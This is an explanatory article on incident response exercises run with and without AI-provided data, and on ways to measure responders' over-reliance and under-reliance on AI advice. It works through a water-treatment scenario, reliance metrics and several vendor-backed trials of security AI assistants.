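# Incident response exercises with and without AI-provided data

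## Incident responders, their exercises and the AI data they receive

An incident response exercise is a planned rehearsal in which the people who would handle a real emergency work through an invented one, while organisers watch how they detect, diagnose and contain it. These responders may be security analysts, dispatchers, nurses, grid operators or incident commanders, and many of them now work with AI-provided data, such as a ranked list of alerts or a machine-written summary. To find out how much its responders rely on these data, an organisation can run comparable exercises in which the data are sound, wrong or missing, and compare the results.

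### Who responders are and what they do

The usual American reference on cybersecurity incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes incident handlers as the people who verify that an incident has occurred, analyse the evidence, set priorities, limit the damage, find the cause and restore operations. Senior leaders may decide whether to shut down a critical service, and outside firms often do some of the monitoring under contract. This matters for exercises because the person with authority to act may see only a summary of what the analysts saw.

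Responders everywhere follow much the same steps: detect, diagnose, contain and recover. NIST's 2012 guide drew them as a cycle that began with preparation and ended with a review. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues treat response as part of an organisation's everyday risk management, with "Detect", "Respond" and "Recover" as the functions that make up the response. A hospital team follows a similar order. A nurse notices that a patient is getting worse, and the team works out why, stabilises the patient and then treats the cause. In all these settings, a wrong diagnosis leads people to contain the wrong problem.

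### Types of exercise

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP) is the standard US doctrine for planning and running exercises. Its 2020 edition describes seven types: four based on discussion (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and three that require participants to act (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). The programme is still in use, and in June 2026 the US government invited comment on its documentation through the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

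In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and participants sit in a room and discuss who would do what, without deploying any equipment. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), an older NIST guide, gives two to eight hours as the typical length. It recommends a short scenario because participants who receive a long one often dissect the story and neglect the objectives. Tabletops cost little and are good at exposing gaps in a plan, such as two managers who each think the other can order a shutdown. They provide weaker evidence about reliance on AI, because someone who says in a meeting that they would check the AI's summary against the logs may not do so when alarms are sounding and they have several other things to attend to.

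A drill has responders carry out a single function, such as switching to manual control, and organisers measure the result against an established standard. A functional exercise covers several functions in real time, usually without moving real crews or vehicles. Most simulator exercises are functional exercises, whether the simulator is a replica control room, a patient mannequin or a copy of a company network. A recent example for students is *EduSOC* (2026), which simulates a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks for attacks. Language models play the student's colleagues, such as those in the network team and local IT. The designers instructed these models to point students towards evidence but not interpret it, since a chatbot that explained the alert would give away the answer. Simulators in general are useful in this way because they let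 organisers decide exactly what the AI supplies.

Full-scale exercises are the most complex and expensive. Several agencies usually take part, and crews and equipment may go to the scene. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, the crews then act as if the incident were real.

### Injects, controllers and after-action reviews

Organisers move a scenario along with injects, which are events or pieces of information they present to participants. An inject might be a phone call from a worried customer or a new alarm on a screen. Under HSEEP, organisers list injects in a master scenario events list, a timeline that shows each inject's scheduled time, apparent sender, recipient and expected response. If participants miss an expected step, controllers can send a contingency inject to give them another chance to meet the objective.

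Facilitators lead discussions, controllers deliver injects and keep the exercise safe, and evaluators record what participants do. The doctrine also includes a "ground truth advisor", who keeps the details of the scenario consistent. This role becomes more important when an exercise includes AI-provided data, because an AI summary is another inject, and someone has to know precisely where it differs from the events of the scenario.

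Immediately after the exercise, participants hold a short discussion, which practitioners call a hotwash. Evaluators then compare what people did with what the plan required, look for the causes of any differences and write an after-action report with a list of corrections. This method works well for its purpose, but it does not measure the effect of AI-provided data. If a team that had such data finds the intruder in ten minutes, evaluators can record that it met its target, but they cannot tell whether the same people would have met it with no AI, or with an AI that was wrong. To find out, the organisers need another run that changes the AI data and as little else as possible.

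### What AI now supplies

The AI data that incident responders receive is best documented in security operations, where its oldest form is the alert, together with the ranking that decides which alerts a person sees first. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications and grouped them by stage of work. Some systems filter out alerts that are probably harmless, others rank the remaining alerts, others combine related alerts into a single account, and generative models help analysts interpret the result. These systems are used because very few alerts are linked to true attacks. In one large operation that the survey cites, the share was only about 0.01% of daily alerts. Filtering therefore saves a great deal of work, but responders cannot easily notice when a filter wrongly suppresses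 an alert, because that alert never reaches them.

Summaries are newer and have spread quickly. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and identified 15 uses of language models. The participants were most positive about language tasks such as writing incident reports and condensing intelligence about new threats. They were much warier of letting a model judge an incident, often because it lacked information about the local systems. One manager described a model that kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. These findings are the perceptions of volunteers interested in the subject, not measurements of how well the models work. The participants' main worry was attacks that nobody notices because everyone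 trusted the output. They expect more of these, and fewer problems with false alarms, as they hand more work to language models.

Recommendations tell the responder what to do. A system that Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built for a large university's SOC combines them with a summary and a verdict. An AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) reads the ticket for an alert, searches the logs, looks up the addresses involved and drafts a report. The draft gives a verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious and proposes what to do next. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets, and the researchers compared each draft with the report that the analyst finally filed:

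| Part of the AI draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| Recommendation | 74 of 108 (69%) |

So these analysts often kept the evidence in an AI report but removed its advice. In 15 cases, for instance, the agent was uncertain about a type of network tunnel, and the analysts closed the case as benign because students at this university routinely set up such tunnels. The numbers do not show whether the analysts relied on the agent too much or too little, because the analysts chose which tickets to give it and read its reasoning before reaching their own verdicts, and Banstola and colleagues could not run a controlled experiment in a working SOC. An exercise can provide a known right answer and a comparable case without the agent, both of which this study lacked.

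AI systems can also respond to incidents themselves. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an application built on a language model already automated parts of incident response at a company with more than 150,000 employees. It handled alerts such as the "impossible traveller", where one account logs in from two distant places within minutes. Analysts disagreed about how much to automate. One thought automated action was too risky, while another pointed out that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is harder to make for a valve or a ventilator, where a wrong action could cause physical harm before anyone reverses it.

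Predictions matter more outside security. In hospitals, software computes a risk score from a patient's vital signs and laboratory results and alerts a nurse when the score indicates possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In electricity control rooms, operators use machine-learning forecasts of demand and wind and solar output to decide how much reserve power to keep ready. A responder can check a summary against the logs straight away, but a prediction is difficult to check when it arrives because the event has not happened yet.

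How often such data are wrong depends on the system and changes with each generation of models. *SecRespond* (July 2026), a benchmark, gave 23 AI models the disk contents and security alerts of ten compromised computers. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed but struggled with intrusions that had set off no alert, and none fully detected and repaired everything on any one machine. Newer models have appeared since, but this pattern can still help scenario writers create a plausible AI error, such as a fluent report that explains the alerts but omits activity that triggered none.

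### Two exercises that are easy to confuse

"AI incident exercise" can mean a rehearsal for the failure or compromise of an AI system. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a slide presentation from the US technology investor In-Q-Tel, describes a 60-minute role-play of this kind. A data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The participants succeed if they make a sound decision about whether to keep the tool running, restrict it or switch it off. Government agencies have also held tabletop exercises of this kind.

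Exercises with and without AI-provided data test how well people handle an incident and how that changes with the AI data they receive. The incident can be anything from a flood to a ransomware attack, and the AI is part of the responders' ordinary equipment.

The two overlap when the AI data are wrong. Responders who notice a bad summary may well report a fault in the AI system, and a clever attacker might have caused it. But the organisers score the response to the original incident, and they need not invent an attack on the AI to explain the error. Brennen cites 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% were unintentional.

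### Four scenarios at a water company

In an invented example, a water company adds sodium hydroxide at its treatment works to keep the water from becoming too acidic. At 02:10 an intruder logs in with a contractor's stolen password and raises the dose sixfold. Nelson and colleagues describe a similar sample incident, in which an attacker uses stolen credentials to give harmful commands to industrial control systems.

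At 02:25 an alarm shows that the water's pH is too high. A plant operator, a security analyst and a shift manager are on duty or on call. Two minutes later the company's AI assistant produces a summary that attributes the reading to a faulty sensor, notes that technicians replaced that sensor three weeks ago, and recommends recalibrating it in the morning.

The summary is wrong, and the team has access to the evidence against it. A second sensor further along the works shows the same rise. The control system's log contains the changed setting, and the remote-access log contains a login by a contractor with no work booked that night. The operator normally looks at the sensors and the analyst at the logins, so they have to talk to each other to work out what happened. The first affected water will leave the site at 03:40. Before then the team should stop the dosing pump, hold the water back,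 test a sample by hand and block the stolen account. Recovery, which means flushing the works and restoring the correct setting, can take longer.

The organisers can run this incident, or a close equivalent, in four ways.

| Scenario | What the responders receive | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Alarms, sensor readings and logs, with no AI summary at any point | How well do they manage on their own? |
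| Aided, with sound data | A summary that connects the login, the changed setting and the rising pH | How much does correct AI help improve the response? |
| Aided, with a seeded error | The summary that attributes the alarm to a faulty sensor | Do they notice the mistake and reject it? |
| Withdrawal | A sound summary that updates every few minutes, then disappears at 02:40 | Can they carry on when the AI data stop partway through? |

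Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call the seeded-error version a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. Organisers deliberately worsen an AI system's output, either by editing it by hand or by instructing the model to mislead, to see whether users follow it. A failure in this scenario does not by itself prove over-reliance, which means following AI advice on a problem that the responder would have solved better alone. The team might have blamed the sensor even without the AI, so the unaided scenario is needed for comparison.

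Responders who lose the AI's data partway through an incident are in a different position from those in the unaided scenario. An unaided team has been reading the logs since the first alarm. A team that loses the AI's data at 02:40 has a half-finished diagnosis from the AI and may not be sure which log it was based on.

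## What over-reliance on AI means and how it is measured

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance on AI as trying to follow its advice on a problem that people would solve more effectively on their own. Whether the water company's team over-relied on the wrong summary therefore depends on how well the same people would have done without it.

### A claim about what would have happened

To say that a team over-relied on AI is to compare what it did with what it would have done without the AI. Organisers cannot observe the unaided result once the team has read the AI's summary, so they have to estimate it. They can ask for an answer before they show the advice, or give a comparable scenario to people who have no AI. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) also suggests building a statistical model of unaided answers and using it to predict what each person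 would have said without advice.

Suppose that 20 teams face the water company's incident unaided and 6 of them blame the sensor. Another 20 similar teams receive the wrong summary, and 14 blame the sensor. The comparison suggests about 8 cases of over-reliance, since roughly 6 teams in the second group would have made the mistake anyway. An organiser who looked only at that group would report all 14. The comparison cannot identify which 8 teams over-relied on the summary, and the estimate would be too low if the summary kept any team from making a mistake it would have made unaided.

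Hunter and colleagues criticise many earlier measures because researchers only counted the wrong suggestions that people accepted and did not compare their work with and without AI. A reliance drill on its own has much the same gap, because organisers have to assume that anyone who accepts the planted mistake would have done better alone. That assumption is safe for a pharmacist who approves a tenfold overdose of a common drug, but much less safe for a junior doctor who accepts a mistake about a rare disease.

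"More effectively" also needs to be defined. For example, an organisation has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for speed before anyone can say which of two responses was better.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes over-reliance more broadly, as relying on language models more than their capabilities warrant, either by accepting wrong output or by delegating decisions that people should make themselves. This covers uses such as personal advice, where no answer is clearly right. The narrower definition is more useful for exercises, because organisers know the right answer and can create the unaided condition.

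### Trust, automation bias, dependence and under-reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and reliance were more likely to follow the AI's advice, but the scores explained only about 18% of the variation (r = 0.425). A staff survey is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do in an exercise.

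Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence. It can produce errors of commission, as when an operator recalibrates a working sensor because the AI recommended it, and errors of omission, as when an analyst ignores a suspicious login because the AI did not flag it. Some papers, including *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), use "automation bias" and "overreliance" as synonyms. Distinguishing them is useful because the bias is only one possible cause of over-reliance. A novice without the bias might weigh all the evidence carefully and still over-rely on the AI by wrongly concluding that it is right.

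The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* divides automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at readily available contrary evidence. This resembles complacency, which means checking too little because a system usually works. In the strong form, people know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Organisers can often tell them apart. An analyst who never opened the remote-access log showed the weak form, and one who saw the contractor's login and still blamed the sensor showed the strong form.

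Dependence concerns what people can still do without the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. An expert who over-relies on a bad summary in one incident may still be able to work without a summary in the next. It is also possible to catch every error in the summaries but have lost the skill to start from raw logs, which only a scenario where the AI is absent or withdrawn would reveal.

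Under-reliance, the opposite error, means rejecting advice that was better than one's own answer. Researchers measure it less often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 reported a measure called over-reliance and 8 reported one called under-reliance. Exercises that contain only bad advice cannot detect under-reliance, because a responder who rejects everything the AI produces will get a perfect score.

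### Forty decisions and five measures

In a hypothetical exercise, a security analyst judges 40 alerts, each either malicious or harmless. The analyst gives a first answer, sees the AI's verdict and then gives a final answer.

| Group | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | 18 |
| B | Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 6 |
| C | Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 4 |
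| D | Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 5 |
| E | Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 3 |
| F | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The analyst's first answers were right on 26 alerts, the AI's answers on 28, and the final answers on 29. If the first answers are a fair guide to what the analyst would have done alone, the three decisions in group E are over-reliance and the four in group C are under-reliance. The common measures give quite different results for these 40 decisions.

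| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice accepted | (E + F) / (D + E + F) | 7/12 = 58% |
| Agreement fraction | (A + B + E + F) / all decisions | 31/40 = 78% |
| Switch fraction | (B + E) / (B + C + D + E) | 9/18 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | B / (B + C) | 6/10 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | D / (D + E) | 5/8 = 63% |

The simplest measure is the share of wrong advice that people accept. Some researchers report the reverse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one. Whoever bears the consequences can use this kind of figure to see how many of the AI's errors got past the human. But it overstates over-reliance, because four of the seven errors that got past the analyst were mistakes the analyst had already made.

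*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. An agreement fraction of 78% is weak evidence of heavy reliance when the analyst and the AI had agreed from the start in 22 of the 31 cases counted. The switch fraction leaves out such cases and measures how often the analyst switched to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing. However, it does not distinguish switches to the right answer from switches to the wrong one.

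Schemmer and colleagues use two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep after receiving wrong advice. A perfect score is 100% on both. Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed at first, because an unchanged answer then doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

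In a test of the measure, 200 online participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. When the AI gave no explanation, participants kept 72% of their correct answers after wrong advice, but they switched to correct advice only 30% of the time when their first answer was wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, they switched to correct advice 39% of the time, and the share of correct answers they kept hardly changed. The main problem was under-reliance, which a study that counted only accepted AI errors would have missed.

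The meaning of a published "over-reliance rate" depends on its denominator. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. For the analyst, this gives 3/18, or 17%. Dividing the same three decisions by the eight cases in which a right first answer met wrong advice gives 38%. Another measure, the share of wrong advice that the analyst accepted, is 58%. Labels also vary. In one scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe, group B counts as "beneficial over-reliance", although the AI helped in these cases.

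### Relying too often or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define over-reliance across a whole set of decisions. Their reliance level, γ, is the probability that someone goes with the AI when the AI's answer differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

One way to measure over-reliance is to compare a person's γ with that of an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them as well as the evidence allows. A person whose γ is higher than the rational decision-maker's over-relies on the AI, and one whose γ is lower under-relies on it.

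Suppose each right answer in the example scores one point, and the evidence in every alert is good enough for a perfect judge to see who is right. This judge would side with the AI in 10 of the 18 disagreements, a reliance level of 56%. The analyst sided with the AI in 9, or 50%, and so under-relied slightly overall. Three of the decisions were still over-reliance by Hunter and colleagues' definition, which applies to each decision separately.

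The framework also shows where the analyst lost points.

| Who decides | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The better of the two sources alone (here the AI) | 28 |
| The analyst with the AI | 29 |
| A perfect judge who sides with the AI as often as the analyst did | 35 |
| A perfect judge with no such limit | 36 |

A perfect combination of human and AI would add 8 points to what the AI achieves alone (36 − 28). Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of these 8 points. The reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, is (36 − 35)/8, or 12.5%. The discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases, is (35 − 29)/8, or 75%. Telling this analyst to trust the AI more, or less, would therefore achieve little, because the analyst needs to get better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

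Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test. The participants had followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original researchers suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

The weakness of this method is that it compares the analyst with a perfect judge. If the alerts gave no clue as to which advice was good, the best policy would be to side with the AI in all 18 disagreements, because it was right in 10 of them. Compared with that policy, the same analyst would appear to under-rely heavily. Organisers who plant the errors themselves can handle this problem better than most researchers, because they know what contrary evidence the responders had. They can also score a missed intruder as a much bigger loss than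 a false alarm, which simple counts do not allow.

### When the advice is a page of text

All these formulas are designed for cases where the AI gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models often don't fit this pattern, because their output may be partly right and may shape how people think about a problem over several exchanges. Ashktorab and colleagues saw this when 34 people used a language model to help write answers to questions about a company's benefits. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added AI text that contradicted it, which is neither acceptance nor rejection.

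A practical solution is to score each claim in an incident summary separately. The water company's summary made at least three claims: that the sensor was faulty, that technicians had replaced it three weeks earlier, and that the repair could wait until morning. The second may well be true. The university analysts described earlier kept the text of most AI reports but changed about a third of the verdicts, so their measured reliance would differ greatly depending on whether an evaluator counted the text or the verdicts.

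### How answering first changes the result

To calculate the switch fraction, Schemmer and colleagues' two measures or Guo and colleagues' reliance level, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the advice. They usually ask for an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. This changes the task, because someone who has already worked through a problem is better prepared to judge the advice and may also be reluctant to abandon their own answer. Schemmer and colleagues think both effects may partly explain why so few of their participants adopted correct advice.

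*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which misleading AI advice had less influence on trainee teachers who made their own judgement first. Some designers therefore ask users to make their own judgement first to reduce over-reliance. The effect may depend on the task. In a study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and the original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the advice and those who saw it immediately.

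In real incidents, the AI's summary often arrives within minutes of the alarm, and nobody asks operators for their own opinion first. An exercise that asks for one will therefore probably make over-reliance look rarer than it is. Organisers can check this by showing some teams the advice immediately and comparing their final answers with those of teams that gave an answer before seeing it.

### Hard cases

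**The responder follows wrong advice but would have erred anyway.** This is group F. It is not over-reliance under Hunter and colleagues' definition, and Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. That seems right for a single answer, but an incident can give the responder time to reconsider. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. An unaided operator who blames the sensor at 02:27 might reconsider after noticing the second sensor at 02:45, whereas an operator might stop looking if the AI has confirmed that first guess. A fair comparison with the unaided scenario should therefore cover the whole response.

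**The responder accepts right advice without checking it.** Every measure above treats this as a success or ignores it. By the strict definition, it is not over-reliance as long as the AI's answer was at least as good as the responder's own. Ibrahim and colleagues regard low verification combined with high reliance as a possible warning sign, even when the usual measures look fine. It makes sense to record this behavior separately, because when an operator accepts a correct summary without opening any logs, the exercise shows very little about what the operator would do if the summary were wrong.

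A responder may defer to an AI summary because time is short. Hunter and colleagues note that a quick and fairly accurate answer can be better than a slow and more accurate one. Suppose an operator working alone would find the real cause at 04:10, half an hour after the affected water leaves the site. Following a wrong summary is then not clearly worse than working alone, because both responses fail. The unaided scenario therefore needs the same deadline as the aided one. If the unaided teams have unlimited time, the comparison will overstate what people can do on their own, and too many decisions will be counted as over-reliance.

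Suppose an AI judges 95 of 100 alerts correctly, and a responder working alone would judge 70 correctly, including three of the five that the AI gets wrong. A responder who always follows the AI scores 95 and, by Hunter and colleagues' definition, over-relies three times. A responder who overrides the AI ten times to try to catch those errors might correct three wrong answers but change seven correct ones to wrong, for a score of 91.

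It would be odd to criticise the person who scored 95. Schemmer and colleagues separate random errors, which nobody can spot, from systematic ones, which have a pattern that people can learn. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often. So the strict definition identifies, with hindsight, the decisions that the AI made worse, but a responder is at fault only if the available evidence could have exposed the error. This distinction will matter more as AI systems improve. Guo and colleagues found it in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even a perfect judge would have gained little from their answers.

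### How common automation bias is

Reviews give no single rate of over-reliance, and their figures vary widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites a 2017 publication in which wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The least experienced rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The figures also compare wrong advice with right advice, so they do not show how many errors the radiologists would have avoided without advice.

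Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. This is encouraging for professional responders, although the mammography results show that experts are not immune. It also means that much of the research has little bearing on professional responders, since 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review relied on lay people or online workers.

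Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed more recent work in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. In a conference summary of that review, they attribute differences in automation bias between people and settings to AI literacy, professional expertise, thinking style, trust, the effort needed to verify advice and the complexity of explanations. They report that explanations often failed to reduce the bias, while more effort spent on verification did reduce complacency. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the evidence on time pressure is mixed, a gap that matters for emergency work.

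People also sometimes rely too little on algorithms. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* summarises experiments in which people avoided algorithms that outperformed them, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake, and others in which people gave algorithms a lot of weight. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its responders tend to over-rely on AI. Older findings also may not apply to AI-written summaries. Fluent, confident text might well make automation bias more likely, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

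## Exercises that compare responders with and without working AI

The simplest way to find out how an AI system affects responders' work is to give it to one group, withhold it from a similar group and compare the results. At the water company, this would mean running only the unaided scenario and the aided scenario with a sound summary. Several studies of security analysts have used this design, most of them backed by the company that sells the product. Researchers in Copenhagen have also used the design with dispatchers answering real emergency calls.

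### Four studies of security analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, which summarises incidents, explains attackers' scripts and suggests next steps. Participants all used the same Microsoft security console, half of them with Copilot and half without, to work through two invented attacks, one with ransomware and one in which a fraudster took over an email account. They answered multiple-choice questions about the scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of what had happened.

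The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran a similar study of Dropzone AI, an agent that investigates security alerts by itself. Each participant investigated two alerts, one about access to files in Amazon's cloud and one about failed logins to a Microsoft account system. The comparison group used Amazon's and Microsoft's ordinary monitoring tools, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

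*Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis* (Yusifbayli, 2025) is a master's thesis from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). Each analyst in the study investigated some simulated incidents by hand and others with Microsoft's Copilot, filling in the same template each time.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) studied a narrower task. Analysts reviewed 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious and decided whether each was malicious. One group had no AI. A second group saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

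| Study | Participants | Assignment | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals and, in a separate round, 149 novices | Random, with or without Copilot | Microsoft, which sells the product |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people with varying experience | Random, with or without Dropzone | Dropzone supported the study; the association analysed the data |
| Yusifbayli | 9 analysts | Everyone worked in both conditions | University thesis, run in the author's private cloud account |
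| Bono | 167 professionals | Random, three groups | Microsoft, which sells the product |

Edelman and colleagues collected their data between October 2023 and January 2024, and newer models have overtaken even those in the 2025 studies, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest. Anyone who repeated the studies today would still face the same measurement problems.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. Ndichu and colleagues classify the Copilot trial as evidence from vendors and preprints, separate from peer-reviewed tests with analysts. They count only a small part of the 87 core studies in their survey as evidence from production or the field. Applying even that label to the Copilot trial seems generous, because its participants were outsiders working in an environment that Microsoft had built for the trial.

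### Gains in speed

In the Copilot trial, professionals were an estimated 23% faster with the AI, and novices about 26% faster. These figures estimate how much longer the unaided group would have needed to match the aided group's accuracy, so they don't describe how long anyone actually took. Edelman and colleagues sensibly made this adjustment because many unaided novices seemed to give up and guess, which is quick.

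The participants' own impressions were much further off. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but novices without it took only about 5 minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the users may have been imagining how long equally accurate work would have taken without Copilot. Either way, organisations should expect responders to overestimate how much time an AI saves them.

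Professionals took 26% longer with Copilot on one task, which was answering questions about how to respond to the attack. This was probably because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and the task was by far the shortest. A newer product may open immediately, but responders still have to read its output, which can take more time than the product saves when the decision is quick. Exercises should therefore time each decision as well as the whole incident.

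The other studies reported larger time savings. Analysts with Dropzone finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. In the TalTech thesis, the average investigation time fell from about 27 minutes to 11, and the total for the 42 investigations in each condition fell from 1,140 minutes to 469. Yusifbayli left out one manual investigation that lasted more than 200 minutes, which makes the saving look smaller. The thesis's counts of incidents completed by each analyst add up to 38, not 42, so the totals are best treated as approximate. The analysts also saw the same or similar incidents in both rounds, so some of the saving could have come from practice.

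Bono measured how many malicious emails an analyst correctly identified per minute, and estimated that the agent multiplied this by 6.5. The estimate assumes that analysts never look at emails the agent has judged harmless, which is how the product normally works. In the experiment they looked at all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards what would have happened if the agent had closed the ones it judged harmless. Under more pessimistic assumptions, with a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the multiple was 3.1.

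This trial is more informative than the others because it included a group that did not know about the AI. By comparing that group with the one that saw the agent's verdicts, Bono could attribute about 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and only 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. A plain comparison of people with and without a product cannot separate the effects of its parts, so an organisation might credit an assistant's explanations with a benefit that comes mostly from sorting the work.

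### Gains in accuracy and how to score them

In the Copilot trial, professionals with the AI scored 9.74 out of 15 for accuracy, 7% higher than the 9.07 scored by those without it. Nearly all of the difference came from questions about attackers' scripts. The two groups did equally well on questions about the facts of the incident and the choice of response.

Novices gained far more, scoring 9.67 with Copilot and 7.15 without it. Their score with Copilot was slightly above that of the unaided professionals. The AI may be able to turn a beginner into a competent analyst, but the result could also be because the questions asked for the kind of information Copilot displays. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were closely linked to what the product could do, and that it may be less good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". In a real incident, analysts often have to do that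 first, such as when they must decide that a script matters before asking an assistant to explain it.

The scoring of the written summaries had a more serious flaw, because the researchers did not ask the language model that graded them to look for unsupported claims. The model only counted how many of 15 key facts, listed by security experts, appeared in each summary. Professionals with Copilot included 6.95 of the facts on average, and those without it included 4.67. But participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and a summary with ten of the facts and three invented claims would have scored higher than one with nine of the facts and no mistakes.

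This measure is also doubtful because novices without AI included 5.89 of the facts, more than the unaided professionals did, yet are unlikely to have understood the attacks better. The novices may just have written more, and experienced analysts may leave out facts that a colleague does not need. Exercise scorers should deduct points for false statements, since even one in an otherwise good summary can lead a team to investigate the wrong problem.

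The Cloud Security Alliance asked a simpler question, which was whether participants correctly judged that an alert needed further action. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the results:

| Alert | Correct with Dropzone | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in Amazon's cloud | 97% | 68% | 29 percentage points |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 22 percentage points |

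The association advertised these results as "22–29% more accurate", which confuses percentage points with percentages. The relative gains were about 43% and 35%. Its press release also attaches the two numbers to the wrong alerts. Virtualization Review gives much higher figures for the unaided group, 86% and 81%, but these do not fit the association's headline.

The association also claims that Dropzone made analysts more resistant to fatigue. The association scored each investigation for completeness, based on seven steps that experts expected. Between the first alert and the second, this score fell by 29% in the unaided group and 16% in the aided group. But everyone investigated only two alerts, which were different. The failed logins may have been harder to investigate thoroughly, or Dropzone may have been better suited to them. To measure fatigue, the organisers would have needed to run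 a longer session and vary the order of the alerts.

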